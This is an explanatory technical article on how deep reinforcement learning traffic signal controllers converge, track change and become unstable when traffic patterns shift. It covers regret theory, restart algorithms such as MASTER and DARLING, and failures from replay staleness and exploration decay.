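# Deep reinforcement learning controllers in fast-changing environments: convergence and reliability in traffic networks

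## What does it mean for a traffic controller to learn, and for its environment to keep changing?

Traffic signals let some streams of vehicles through a road junction while others wait, and a signal controller sets how long each stream gets. Most controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Over the past decade, researchers have also built controllers that develop their own rules by trial and error, usually in a traffic simulator, with a method called deep reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. "Deep" means that the agent stores what it has learned in a neural network.

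Much of the theory behind deep reinforcement learning assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed. Traffic violates this assumption daily. Rush hours come and go, a lorry blocks a lane, a detector fails, or the signals at the next junction change their behaviour. How well a controller copes depends largely on how quickly traffic changes compared with how quickly the controller learns.

### Conventional signals

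Engineers group compatible traffic movements into phases, and the movements in a phase get a green light together. Fixed-time signals run through the phases on a pre-set timetable. Actuated signals use detectors, often wire loops in the road surface, to extend a green while vehicles keep arriving, up to a maximum. Adaptive signals recalculate timings in real time, usually across a group of junctions. According to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Transport Planning and Design Manual* (2025), a signal whose timings never vary is rarely satisfactory, but a well-managed system that switches between fixed plans by time of day can match a responsive one.

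The two best-known adaptive systems date from the 1970s and early 1980s. SCOOT, from Britain, places its detectors far upstream of the junction, estimates the queues with a traffic model and shifts the timings in small, frequent steps. SCATS, from Sydney, relies mainly on detectors at the stop line. According to a National Academies Press review of ten adaptive systems, it uses no traffic model and reacts to the traffic it has just measured. SCATS now runs at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are* page. Researchers also compare learned controllers with max-pressure control, a simple rule that gives green to the phase with the largest weighted difference between upstream and downstream queues.

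Actuated and adaptive signals respond to traffic without learning. SCOOT, for example, changes the signal timings, but the procedure that calculates them stays as its engineers wrote it. A learning controller changes the procedure itself. A frozen policy, meaning a trained controller whose neural network is not updated after it goes into service, resembles SCOOT in this respect because it responds to every queue it measures using a fixed rule.

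### One junction as a decision problem

Alegre et al. (2021), in *Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control*, give a compact version of the problem for a simulated junction. Every five seconds the agent reads the junction's state, which consists of the current green phase, the time since that green began, and the density and queue for each phase. Density is the number of vehicles on the approach roads divided by the number that would fit. Queue is the number of those vehicles moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, divided by the same capacity.

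The agent then either keeps the current phase or changes it. It can change the phase only after ten seconds of green and must change it once the green has lasted fifty seconds. Each change requires two seconds of yellow. The reward is the fall in total waiting time. If the vehicles approaching the junction had waited a total of 300 seconds before the action and 240 seconds after it, the reward is 60; if the total rises, the reward is negative. Most designs are variations on this one. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses nearly the same state. The survey *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization of Traffic Efficiency* (2025) lists average speed as an option for the state and phase length as an option for the action.

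The standard mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the transition probabilities do not change over time, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit, and this is the assumption that matters most for traffic.

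A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Alegre et al. set γ to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 decisions, or a little over eight minutes at one decision every five seconds.

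The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the correct values for the best policy would need nothing more, since it could pick the action with the largest value in every state. Q-learning estimates those values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

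Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the table holds 50 for "keep" in some state, the reward is 4, the best value in the next state is 60, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 4 + 0.99 × 60 = 63.4, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 50 to 51.34. The agent also takes a random action with some small probability ε, to gather evidence on actions that currently look poor. In a fixed MDP, with enough exploration and under mild conditions, the table converges to the correct values.

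### From a table to a neural network

Tables become too large for most real junctions. Alegre et al. rounded density and queue to ten levels each, so a junction with two phases has 10,000 combinations of readings, before counting the current phase or the elapsed green time. With eight phases there would be 10¹⁶. A neural network avoids this problem by computing Q(s, a) from the state with a limited number of adjustable weights and giving similar values to similar states.

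The deep Q-network is based directly on Q-learning. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2021) defines its training objective as the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′). The target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. Q̄ comes from a second copy of the network that the training program updates only occasionally, so the target doesn't shift with every update. The program also uses experience replay, storing past interactions and training on samples drawn from them. Consecutive moments at a junction are very similar, and sampling from a large store reduces the correlation between training examples.

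In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the probability of each action, so the controller doesn't need to choose the action with the largest value. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises expected return. Many of these methods also train a second network to estimate values, which they use to judge whether an action turned out better than usual. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, also limits how far a single round of training can move the policy away from the one that collected the data. Deep Q-networks and PPO both use the same weights for every state, so training on this evening's traffic also alters the response to tomorrow morning's, whereas a correction to a table changes only one entry.

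### What "converge" can mean

People who train such controllers use "converge" in at least three senses. It can mean that the weights settle, so that further training hardly changes them; that performance settles, so that average waiting time stops rising or falling; or that performance settles near the best any policy could achieve in the current traffic. Only the last of these benefits road users, so "convergence" on its own is best kept for that sense.

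A controller can perform badly even when its weights have stopped changing. Alegre et al. trained agents on one traffic pattern, then set α and ε to zero when the pattern changed, which froze the learned values. Waiting time rose quickly and kept oscillating. Weights and choices can also keep changing when the environment does not. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a typical deep Q-network training on Atari video games changes its preferred action in a large fraction of states within a few updates. Switching between two actions of almost equal value has little effect on performance, so it is better to monitor delay on the road than the weights. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines convergence separately for behaviour and for performance for much the same reason.

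A controller can also converge to a poor policy. In another experiment, Alegre et al. gave some agents both density and queue readings and others only queue readings. The queue-only agents learned faster because they had fewer states to explore, but they settled on a policy with longer waits. They may have been doing about as well as queue readings allow, in which case the gap comes more from the sensors than from the learning.

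When the environment keeps changing, the best policy may change with it, so the realistic aim is tracking, which means continually adjusting the policy to stay close to the current best one. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most deployed systems face such problems whenever a reward signal remains available after deployment, but they accept that a fixed policy is enough when the environment is within the agent's capacity and resources. For traffic, the question is whether one policy, using the sensors a junction actually has, can handle every traffic pattern the junction will meet.

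### What changes, and how

Non-stationarity is change over time in the transition probabilities or the rewards that the controller faces. The same action in the same state then has different odds of leading to each next state, or earns a different reward. Busy roads alone do not make a problem non-stationary, since long queues are just another state.

The simulation by Alegre et al. shows how this happens. Their network was a grid of sixteen junctions with traffic running north–south and west–east. In one traffic pattern, or context, a vehicle entered every three seconds on each of eight routes. In the other, a vehicle entered every six seconds on each north–south route and every two seconds on each west–east route. Total traffic was the same, but if a signal holds a north–south green for five more seconds, starting from the same queues, the west–east queue grows faster in the second context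 than in the first. The transition probabilities therefore differ between the contexts, and the agent is not told which one is in force.

| Source of change | What differs for the controller | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | How fast each queue grows | Recurring (peaks) or gradual (growth in traffic) |
| Incidents, roadworks, weather | How many vehicles clear the junction per second of green | Abrupt |
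| Other learning controllers | When and in what numbers vehicles arrive from next door | Continual while the neighbours train |
| Missing or failed sensors | What the controller can measure, with the traffic itself unchanged | Abrupt when a detector fails, permanent when nobody installed one |
| New priorities, such as favouring buses | The reward | Abrupt |

Neighbouring controllers are an awkward case because they are part of the system. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of the next state at one junction depends on the policies at all the others, so the learning problem there changes whenever a neighbour updates its policy. The past interactions in the replay store then no longer reflect how the junction behaves.

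The table includes sensors because what an agent can observe affects whether its environment seems to change. Gazi and colleagues note that an environment with fixed rules will look as if it is changing if the agent cannot observe the full state. Conversely, an agent that measures enough about arriving traffic can sometimes treat two contexts as two regions of a single fixed problem. Alegre et al. found evidence for this when traffic returned to an earlier pattern. Agents with density and queue readings continued without disruption, while queue-only agents had to relearn because later experience had overwritten the values that used to work. When queues were rounded to four levels instead of ten, total waiting time after one change rose as much as threefold. Alegre et al. conclude that poor sensing hurt performance more than the changes in traffic did. That result comes from one simulated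 grid, two contexts and tabular Q-learning, so the ranking may not carry over to larger networks, though the mechanism should.

The form of a change matters as much as its source. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, classify changes for agents whose weights stay frozen, and much of their scheme fits traffic well. After an abrupt change, such as a collision that closes a lane, the controller needs to detect the change quickly and discard old evidence. During gradual drift, such as the growth in trips as a new housing estate fills up, it needs to keep updating its estimates. When patterns recur, it needs memory, because what it learned last Monday morning is useful again this Monday, and a method that forgets quickly loses it. Changes also differ in how visible they are to the controller, since a road authority can announce planned roadworks in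 advance, whereas an unreported breakdown shows up only through its effect on queues. Several learning methods assume that the pattern of change is known, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) counts this as a practical weakness because such patterns are often hard to track.

### Change time against learning time

Much of the difficulty depends on the time between changes large enough to alter the best policy, divided by the time the learner needs to converge. Run and Ding offer a usable measure of convergence time, the number of steps after a change until average performance over a short window reaches a chosen fraction of what the best policy for the new conditions would achieve.

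When the time between traffic changes is much longer than the time the controller needs to learn, the controller stays near the best policy most of the time and needs only a brief period of relearning after each change. When the two times are about equal, it finishes learning about when the traffic changes again. When the time between changes is shorter than the learning time, it never converges.

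In experiments by Alegre et al., traffic changed every 20,000 steps. By about step 10,000, the learning agents had reduced total waiting time to around 500 seconds, compared with around 2,200 under a fixed-time plan. The time between changes was therefore roughly twice the learning time, and agents starting from scratch would spend half of each period learning. The true ratio may be lower, because beating a fixed plan is easier than coming close to the best policy. The exploration schedule implies that each step is one second, so learning took nearly three hours, and a two-hour morning peak would end before an untrained controller had learned to handle it.

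The ratio depends on the controller as well as the traffic. Better sensors can shorten the learning time almost to nothing for a pattern the agent has seen before, as the density readings did. Training in a simulator before deployment can also shorten it if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The time between changes can be hard to define, because gradual drift has no clear gaps and a neighbouring agent that keeps learning changes the problem at every update. In those cases theorists instead measure the total change over a period, which they call the variation budget.

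The same ratio mattered to traffic engineers in the 1970s, whose systems measured the traffic and switched to the most suitable of several stored timing plans. According to the National Academies Press review, changing plans took time and disrupted traffic, and demand might have changed by the time the new plan was running. Switching more often matched the plans more closely to the traffic, but the signals could then spend most of their time in transition. Engineers in Britain and Australia developed SCOOT and SCATS in response.

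## What does theory guarantee when the environment keeps changing?

The proof that tabular Q-learning converges rests on three conditions, which Regehr and Ayoub (2021) set out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*:

- The environment is a single finite MDP that never changes.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates (or step sizes) α on successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

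The step sizes α need an infinite sum so that the agent can correct an initial error of any size, and their squares need a finite sum so that random noise averages out. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both requirements, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. A constant α of 0.1 fails the second requirement, because its squares add up to infinity.

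A change in traffic breaks the fixed-MDP condition, since there is no longer one set of correct values to converge to. The conditions on visits and step sizes may still hold, but they help less. Visits from before the change reflect the old traffic, and step sizes that have shrunk over a long period are too small to correct the table quickly. If traffic changed only once, the table would still eventually converge, because the remaining step sizes still add up to infinity. But the theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, so it cannot guarantee that a controller will adapt within a two-hour peak.

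### A value that jumps

The effect of the step size α is easiest to see for an action that ends the task at once. The action's value is its average reward, and the Q-learning update reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward received. Suppose the average reward has long been 10 and then jumps to 20.

If an agent has visited a state and action 1,000 times and estimates the reward at 10 when the true average jumps to 20, its learning rate α determines how quickly the estimate catches up. With a constant α of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a fraction 0.9ᵐ is left m visits after the jump. The estimate reaches about 19 after 22 visits. With α = 1/n, where n counts all visits, the estimate is the plain average of every reward so far, and the fraction left is 1,000/(1,000 + m). The estimate is then only 10.2 after 22 visits and takes 9,000 to reach 19. If this state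 and action came up once every 90 seconds, 22 visits would take 33 minutes and 9,000 would take more than nine days.

With a constant step size α, the estimate never stops fluctuating because it always depends on the latest few rewards. For independent rewards, its standard deviation settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single reward.

| Step size | Visits to close 90% of the gap | Noise in the estimate, relative to one reward |
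|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 22 | 23%, permanently |
| Constant, 0.01 | 230 | 7%, permanently |
| 1/n, after 1,000 visits | 9,000 | 3%, and falling as long as nothing changes |

The same thing happens in full Q-learning, where values depend on later states. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves that, with a constant step size, the table converges to a fixed probability distribution rather than to fixed numbers. The centre of that distribution is also slightly wrong, partly because each update takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. According to *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024), this bias is in general of order √α, where α is the step size, so a step size four times smaller only halves it. Under stricter assumptions, the bias is proportional to α.

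### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

For a controller that tracks a moving best policy, the natural measure of success is how little reward it loses along the way. Theorists usually split time into episodes of H steps each, which for a junction might be one morning peak. Dynamic regret is the sum, over all episodes, of

(value of the best policy for that episode) − (value of the policy the learner used)

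The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the single best fixed policy. In the two traffic contexts that Alegre et al. simulated, that policy might be a compromise, and a controller that matched it could have zero static regret but still make drivers wait longer than necessary in both. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) therefore uses dynamic regret.

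How much regret is unavoidable depends on how much the environment changes, which the variation budget Δ measures. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition for tabular problems. For each step of the episode, Δ counts the largest change in any expected reward and the largest change in any transition distribution from one episode to the next, summed over all steps and episodes. The change in a distribution is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. If roadworks move a probability of 0.3 from "the queue clears" to "the queue remains", the distribution changes by 0.6.

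This definition of Δ is harsh for traffic in some ways. A change in a state that the junction almost never enters counts as much as one during rush hour. Δ also grows by the same amount each time traffic goes from the morning pattern to the midday one and back, even though a controller with a good memory would have nothing new to learn.

### Why algorithms restart

The simplest way to handle change is to restart learning from scratch at regular intervals. RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm by Mao and colleagues, does this for Q-learning. At each restart it resets every entry in the Q-table to the highest possible value, so every action looks promising until the agent has tried it enough times to estimate its value.

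Choosing the restart interval involves a trade-off, and a rough calculation gives the known regret bound. In this calculation, the agent restarts every W steps over a total of T steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and constants are omitted.

1. Learning from scratch costs about √W in lost reward per interval. There are T/W intervals, so relearning costs T/√W in total.
2. Within an interval, the agent relies on data up to W steps old. Each unit of change can mislead it for up to W steps, so stale data cost about ΔW in total.
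3. The two costs are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each then comes to Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Short restart intervals waste time on relearning, and long ones leave the agent relying on what it learned from old traffic conditions. Chen and Luo (2022), in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, find the same trade-off in tasks where the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost, as a vehicle does when choosing a route. They use separate restart intervals for costs and transitions because changes in each affect the unavoidable regret differently.

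No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove a lower bound of the same order, Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In their construction, the environment switches to a new, hard-to-learn problem at regular intervals, so what the learner finds out in one interval doesn't help in the next.

### Constant change means constant loss

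If Δ stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, because the bound grows as T^(2/3), more slowly than T. But there is no reason to expect a fixed Δ in traffic, since next year will bring as many peaks and breakdowns as this one. If change arrives at a constant rate δ per step, then Δ = δT, the bound becomes δ^(1/3)·T, and the bound on the average loss per step stays at δ^(1/3) however long the controller runs.

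With constants omitted, a rate of change of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.1 per step, a tenth of the maximum reward, and the best restart interval is 100 steps. If the environment changes eight times faster, the loss is 0.2 and the best interval is 25 steps. Because the loss grows with the cube root of the rate, much more volatile traffic increases it only moderately, but halving it requires traffic that changes eight times more slowly. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, also conclude that, under gradual drift, the loss per step can vanish only if the environment settles down.

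Abrupt changes with stable periods between them are easier to handle. If the environment changes L times in T steps and the agent restarts at exactly the right moments, it learns from scratch on about L stretches of T/L steps each, and its total loss is about √(LT). With one change every 1,000 steps, the loss is about 0.03 per step instead of 0.1. But the loss per step still does not vanish if the changes continue at that rate.

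### Forgetting less

Nonaka and colleagues criticize RestartQ-UCB for forgetting everything it has learned and for restarting on schedule whether or not anything has changed. Their "partial" restart keeps the learned table and raises each entry only by the most that its true value could have changed, given the variation budget. Their "adaptive" restart decides when to restart by comparing rewards across windows as long as the agent's initial learning period. Suppose the agent collected a reward of 20 in its first window, while it was learning, 80 in its best window, and 50 in the latest. With n windows left, it can expect to collect 50n if it continues and 20 + 80(n − 1) if it restarts, so restarting is better only if n is greater than 2. On a road, n would be the number of windows until the next change, so a controller with these numbers should continue without restarting through any disruption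 shorter than two learning periods.

Variants built on these ideas cut dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by 74% in randomly generated MDPs and by 91% in a problem designed to be hard to explore. These are small artificial tests, and Nonaka and colleagues report the gains as empirical, without giving a new regret bound for the adaptive version. Still, the results show that a method with a near-optimal bound can have much more regret than necessary when the environment is not the worst case.

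### When nobody knows how much will change

The best restart interval depends on Δ, and a road authority doesn't know next month's Δ. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, a method that doesn't need to know Δ. It runs several copies of any learning algorithm that works well in a nearly fixed environment, each with a different lifetime. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, one copy lasts the whole block, and a typical random schedule adds about four copies of 64 steps and about 32 copies of a single step. Of the copies scheduled at any moment, the shortest-lived one chooses the actions and the others wait.

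MASTER also runs two tests. The first checks whether a fresh copy earns clearly more than the older estimates allowed, which suggests that a once-poor policy has become good. The second checks whether rewards fall well below what the copies predicted, which suggests that a good policy has become poor. If either test detects such a change, MASTER restarts from scratch. Wei and Luo's theorem gives a regret of order min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)}, the best possible rate for either kind of change, and the algorithm needs neither L nor Δ as input.

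MASTER's regret bound was the leading result of its kind for several years, but it has turned out to offer little in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved in 2024 that MASTER's tests cannot trigger in runs shorter than about 1.24 billion steps, which is nearly 200 years at one decision every five seconds. The regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In practice, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

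Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, later reported a more basic problem, an error in the proof. MASTER decides at random when to start each copy. One lemma conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of those random choices, but still uses the original probabilities. The regret analysis depends on that lemma, and they see no way to repair it. The theorem might still be true, but it currently lacks a valid proof. The objection comes from a single research group, but it concerns a specific step that anyone can check.

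*DARLING* also contains the strongest replacement guarantee so far. Its method adds occasional probing episodes to an ordinary learner. In these episodes it picks actions at random and uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed. When a test signals a change, the learner restarts. For a tabular problem with S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N abrupt changes, the regret is of order √(S·A·H³·N·T), apart from logarithmic factors, and the method does not need to know N. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better, which is the first such lower bound for episodic MDPs with abrupt changes.

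The guarantee requires changes to be far enough apart for the tests to collect data before and after each one, and random actions to reach every state with some minimum probability. Traffic may meet neither condition. A crash can happen ten minutes after a lane closure, and some jams arise only after an unusual sequence of events. Choosing green lights at random would also delay drivers at a live junction. In simulation, DARLING earned more reward than every competitor across ten small benchmarks of 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 abrupt changes on average, even though almost all of these experiments violated its assumptions.

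| Method | What it must know in advance | Regret, showing only time and change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Δ | Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Forgets everything on a fixed schedule |
| Parameter-free restarts, Zhou and colleagues | Nothing about Δ | Δ^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | Slower rate; linear models only |
| MASTER, Wei and Luo | Nothing about Δ or L | min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)} | Error in the proof; tests almost never trigger |
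| DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues | Nothing about N | √(NT) | Well-separated changes and reachable states; tables and linear models only |

Not knowing Δ can weaken a method's guarantee. At a change rate of 0.001, the bound for the method by Zhou and colleagues gives a loss of about 0.18 per step, compared with 0.1 for the best possible rate.

Work from October 2026 on bandit problems, which have a choice of actions but no changing state, reaches similar conclusions. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many kinds of bandit, again on condition that changes are detectable and well separated. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that some of the loss is unavoidable even when rewards contain no noise, because an agent must keep checking options that may have improved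 while it wasn't using them. In that setting, a single policy that has to compete with algorithms given the right budget suffers a loss of order at least (T/A)^(1/4). Similarly, if a phase order was poor before roadworks, a signal controller must try it again to find out whether it is now good.

### Computing a new solution

Regret measures the reward that an agent loses while it gathers evidence. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) instead studies the computation needed to update a solution when the change is known. It starts with a solved MDP and makes the smallest possible change. For one action in one state, some probability moves from one next state to another, which alters only two numbers.

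In the worst case, each such update takes time almost proportional to S × A × H, the number of entries in the table. Solving the problem again by sampling takes time proportional to the same product, multiplied by factors for the horizon and the required accuracy, so updating the old solution saves little time over starting again. This limit also applies to approximate solutions, because a faster algorithm could not distinguish a problem whose best policy earns at least H/4 from one whose best policy never earns more than H/100.

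The theorem assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproved. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm can solve every logical satisfiability problem much faster than by trying every combination of true and false values. It is stronger than P ≠ NP.

The proof builds an MDP that encodes a search problem. The agent chooses one of a large number of sets, lands on a random member of it, and earns a reward if that member also belongs to a separate target set. Its best policy is to choose a set that contains the whole target, if one exists. Each round of small updates replaces the target, after which any of the sets might be the best choice. An algorithm that could always update its answer quickly would find sets containing their targets faster than the hypothesis allows.

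Updating a solution takes much less computation when a new action is added than when existing actions change. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average computation per added action depends on the horizon and the accuracy but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise the value of a state, so the algorithm can wait until a value has risen noticeably before passing the change on to other states. Because values have a ceiling, this can happen only a limited number of times. The advantage disappears if a nearly exact solution is needed. Giving a signal an extra phase counts as adding an action, at least if the phase doesn't alter how drivers behave under the old ones. A lane closure requires more computation because it changes what existing actions do.

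### What a worst case implies for a junction

The worst-case theorem shows that no algorithm can update the solution to every MDP with little computation after every small change, unless the hypothesis it relies on is false. A particular change on a particular road may still be easy to handle, as Papadimitriou and Peng point out. They take their result as a reason for exploring more after a change and restarting once exploration stops helping.

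The theorem's practical importance also depends on the size of the problem. A single two-phase junction, with the ten-level readings that Alegre et al. used, has about 20,000 table entries, which a computer can recalculate in moments. The theorem is a serious concern when one controller runs many junctions, because treating the paper's grid of sixteen as a single MDP would give 10⁶⁴ combinations of readings.

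The regret bounds also look very pessimistic next to the experiments. In those simulations, traffic changed once every 4,000 decisions. Putting that rate and 20,000 table entries into the DARLING formula, with the shortest possible episodes and no constants, gives a loss of about 2.2 per decision, on a scale where the maximum is 1. In the worst case, a learner would have no time to learn anything useful between changes. Yet the simulated agents were far ahead of a fixed-time plan after about 2,000 decisions, when they could have tried at most a tenth of their table entries. This is probably because a real junction enters only a small share of its possible states. For example, density and queue tend to rise together, so most combinations never occur. The worst-case MDPs in the proofs have no such structure.

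### How little of this covers deep networks

Nearly all of these results are for problems whose states and actions can be listed in a table. The main extension is to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. Zhou and colleagues proved the first dynamic regret bounds for such models, and *DARLING* covers them under extra conditions. In these bounds, d replaces the number of states, which makes large problems manageable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* goes further and allows any dynamics within a class of smooth functions that the designer fixes in advance, as long as their total drift stays within a limit.

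A deep network learns its own features, and those features shift as training continues. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that something similar to their hardness result holds for function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula, but they leave the question open. The restart methods MASTER and DARLING accept any learner that has a proven regret bound in a fixed environment. The deep Q-networks and PPO agents that traffic researchers train have no such bound, so putting one inside a restart scheme gives no guarantee about delay. A deep network can also become unstable in training even when the traffic stays the same.

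## Why can a deep network become unstable or stop learning after a change?

A change in traffic makes most training failures in deep networks more likely or more harmful. Almost all the evidence comes from Atari games, image recognition and simulated robots. Signal controllers use the same algorithms, so the mechanisms should also apply to traffic, though the reported numbers may not.

### Value estimates that diverge

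A deep Q-network uses the same weights for all states, so correcting one value also changes the values of similar states. These may include the next state, whose value the program used to calculate the target, so the correction can change the target too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this instability with a 1997 example that has a single weight, w. The value estimate is w in one state and 2w in the state that follows. At a junction, these states could be a queue and a queue twice as long. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is 0.98w above the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update therefore multiplies w by 1.098. The update also raises the second state's value, so the next target is higher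 still. Starting from 1, w reaches about 107 after 50 updates and about 11,500 after 100. The weight keeps growing in this way for any γ above 1/2.

An agent that learned only from its current behaviour would avoid this problem, because it would pass through the second state several times for each visit to the first, and updates to the second state pull w down. The estimates diverge only when the program updates the first state without updating the second often enough. This kind of divergence requires the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning), which researchers call the deadly triad. According to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective.

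A deep Q-network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which together can make learning unstable. A change in traffic probably makes the training more off-policy. After a surge in demand, the replay memory still holds mostly experience with short queues, so the network rarely corrects its value estimates for long queues, even though it uses them to build its training targets.

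Target networks help by holding the target fixed for a while. In the example, if the program copies w into the target network every 50 updates, w rises to about 1.98 in the first 50 updates instead of 107. But w still nearly doubles with every copy, so the target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a well-chosen copying interval can guarantee convergence under certain regularity conditions. The one-weight example must fall outside those conditions, since w grows at any copying interval.

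Real networks diverge less severely. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 configurations of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft-diverging" if any of its value estimates exceeded 100.

- Without a target network, 61% of runs soft-diverged. Many estimates passed a million, but none grew without bound, and most later fell back to plausible sizes.
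- With double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and the target network evaluates it, the rate was about 10%.
- Summing ten real rewards before using an estimate, instead of one, cut the rate for plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%.
- Sampling surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%.

Training runs with unrealistic value estimates usually played badly. Engineers can check a signal controller for unrealistic estimates too, since the largest possible value is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ.

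Noisy measurements make divergence more likely. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and a value network from replayed data. When they added strong noise to the sensor readings of a four-legged robot learning to run, the value estimates exploded and training never recovered. Vehicle detectors that miscount would also add noise, though probably in a different pattern.

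### Training on traffic that no longer exists

A typical controller described in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2017) stores past interactions in a fixed-size memory, discards the oldest when the memory is full, and trains on 32 random samples at a time. The samples are not labeled with the traffic pattern that produced them.

A memory of a million interactions, as in the Atari experiments, holds 58 days of traffic at one decision every five seconds. Two hours after a lane closes, only 1,440 interactions, or 0.14%, come from the new conditions, and only about one batch in 22 contains any of them. With a memory of 50,000, which covers three days, a batch contains about one new interaction on average.

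The network therefore learns a weighted average of the old and new rewards. If holding a green in some state used to earn a reward of 60 and now earns 20, and a tenth of the stored examples are new, the best fit is 56. The controller keeps giving long greens to a movement that can no longer use them, and bootstrapping spreads the error to the value estimates of earlier states.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, derive how quickly the signal from new data fades. If the memory keeps growing and the program samples it evenly, the newest data have a weight of 1/k in the k-th round, so in round 100 they supply 1% of the training signal. Wu and colleagues sample older data less often, with the probability falling steadily with age down to a floor. This raised scores by 13.7% to 30.1% in tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Favouring old samples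 did worse than even sampling, which supports their explanation.

PPO avoids stale data by discarding its interactions after each round of training, so it needs far more new data. A single live junction produces only 17,280 decisions a day.

### Exploration that ended before the change

Designers usually reduce the share of random actions, ε, as training proceeds. If traffic changes after that, the controller keeps correcting its estimates for the actions it usually takes, so it will abandon one that has become bad. But its estimates for the other actions stay at their old values, so nothing prompts it to try one that has become much better.

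A little remaining exploration may not be enough. With ε at 0.01 and two actions, the controller tries the less-favoured one about once in 200 decisions, or every 17 minutes. If the better plan requires four such choices in a row, the controller will make them by chance about once in 1.6 billion decisions, or 250 years, unless the first already looks promising.

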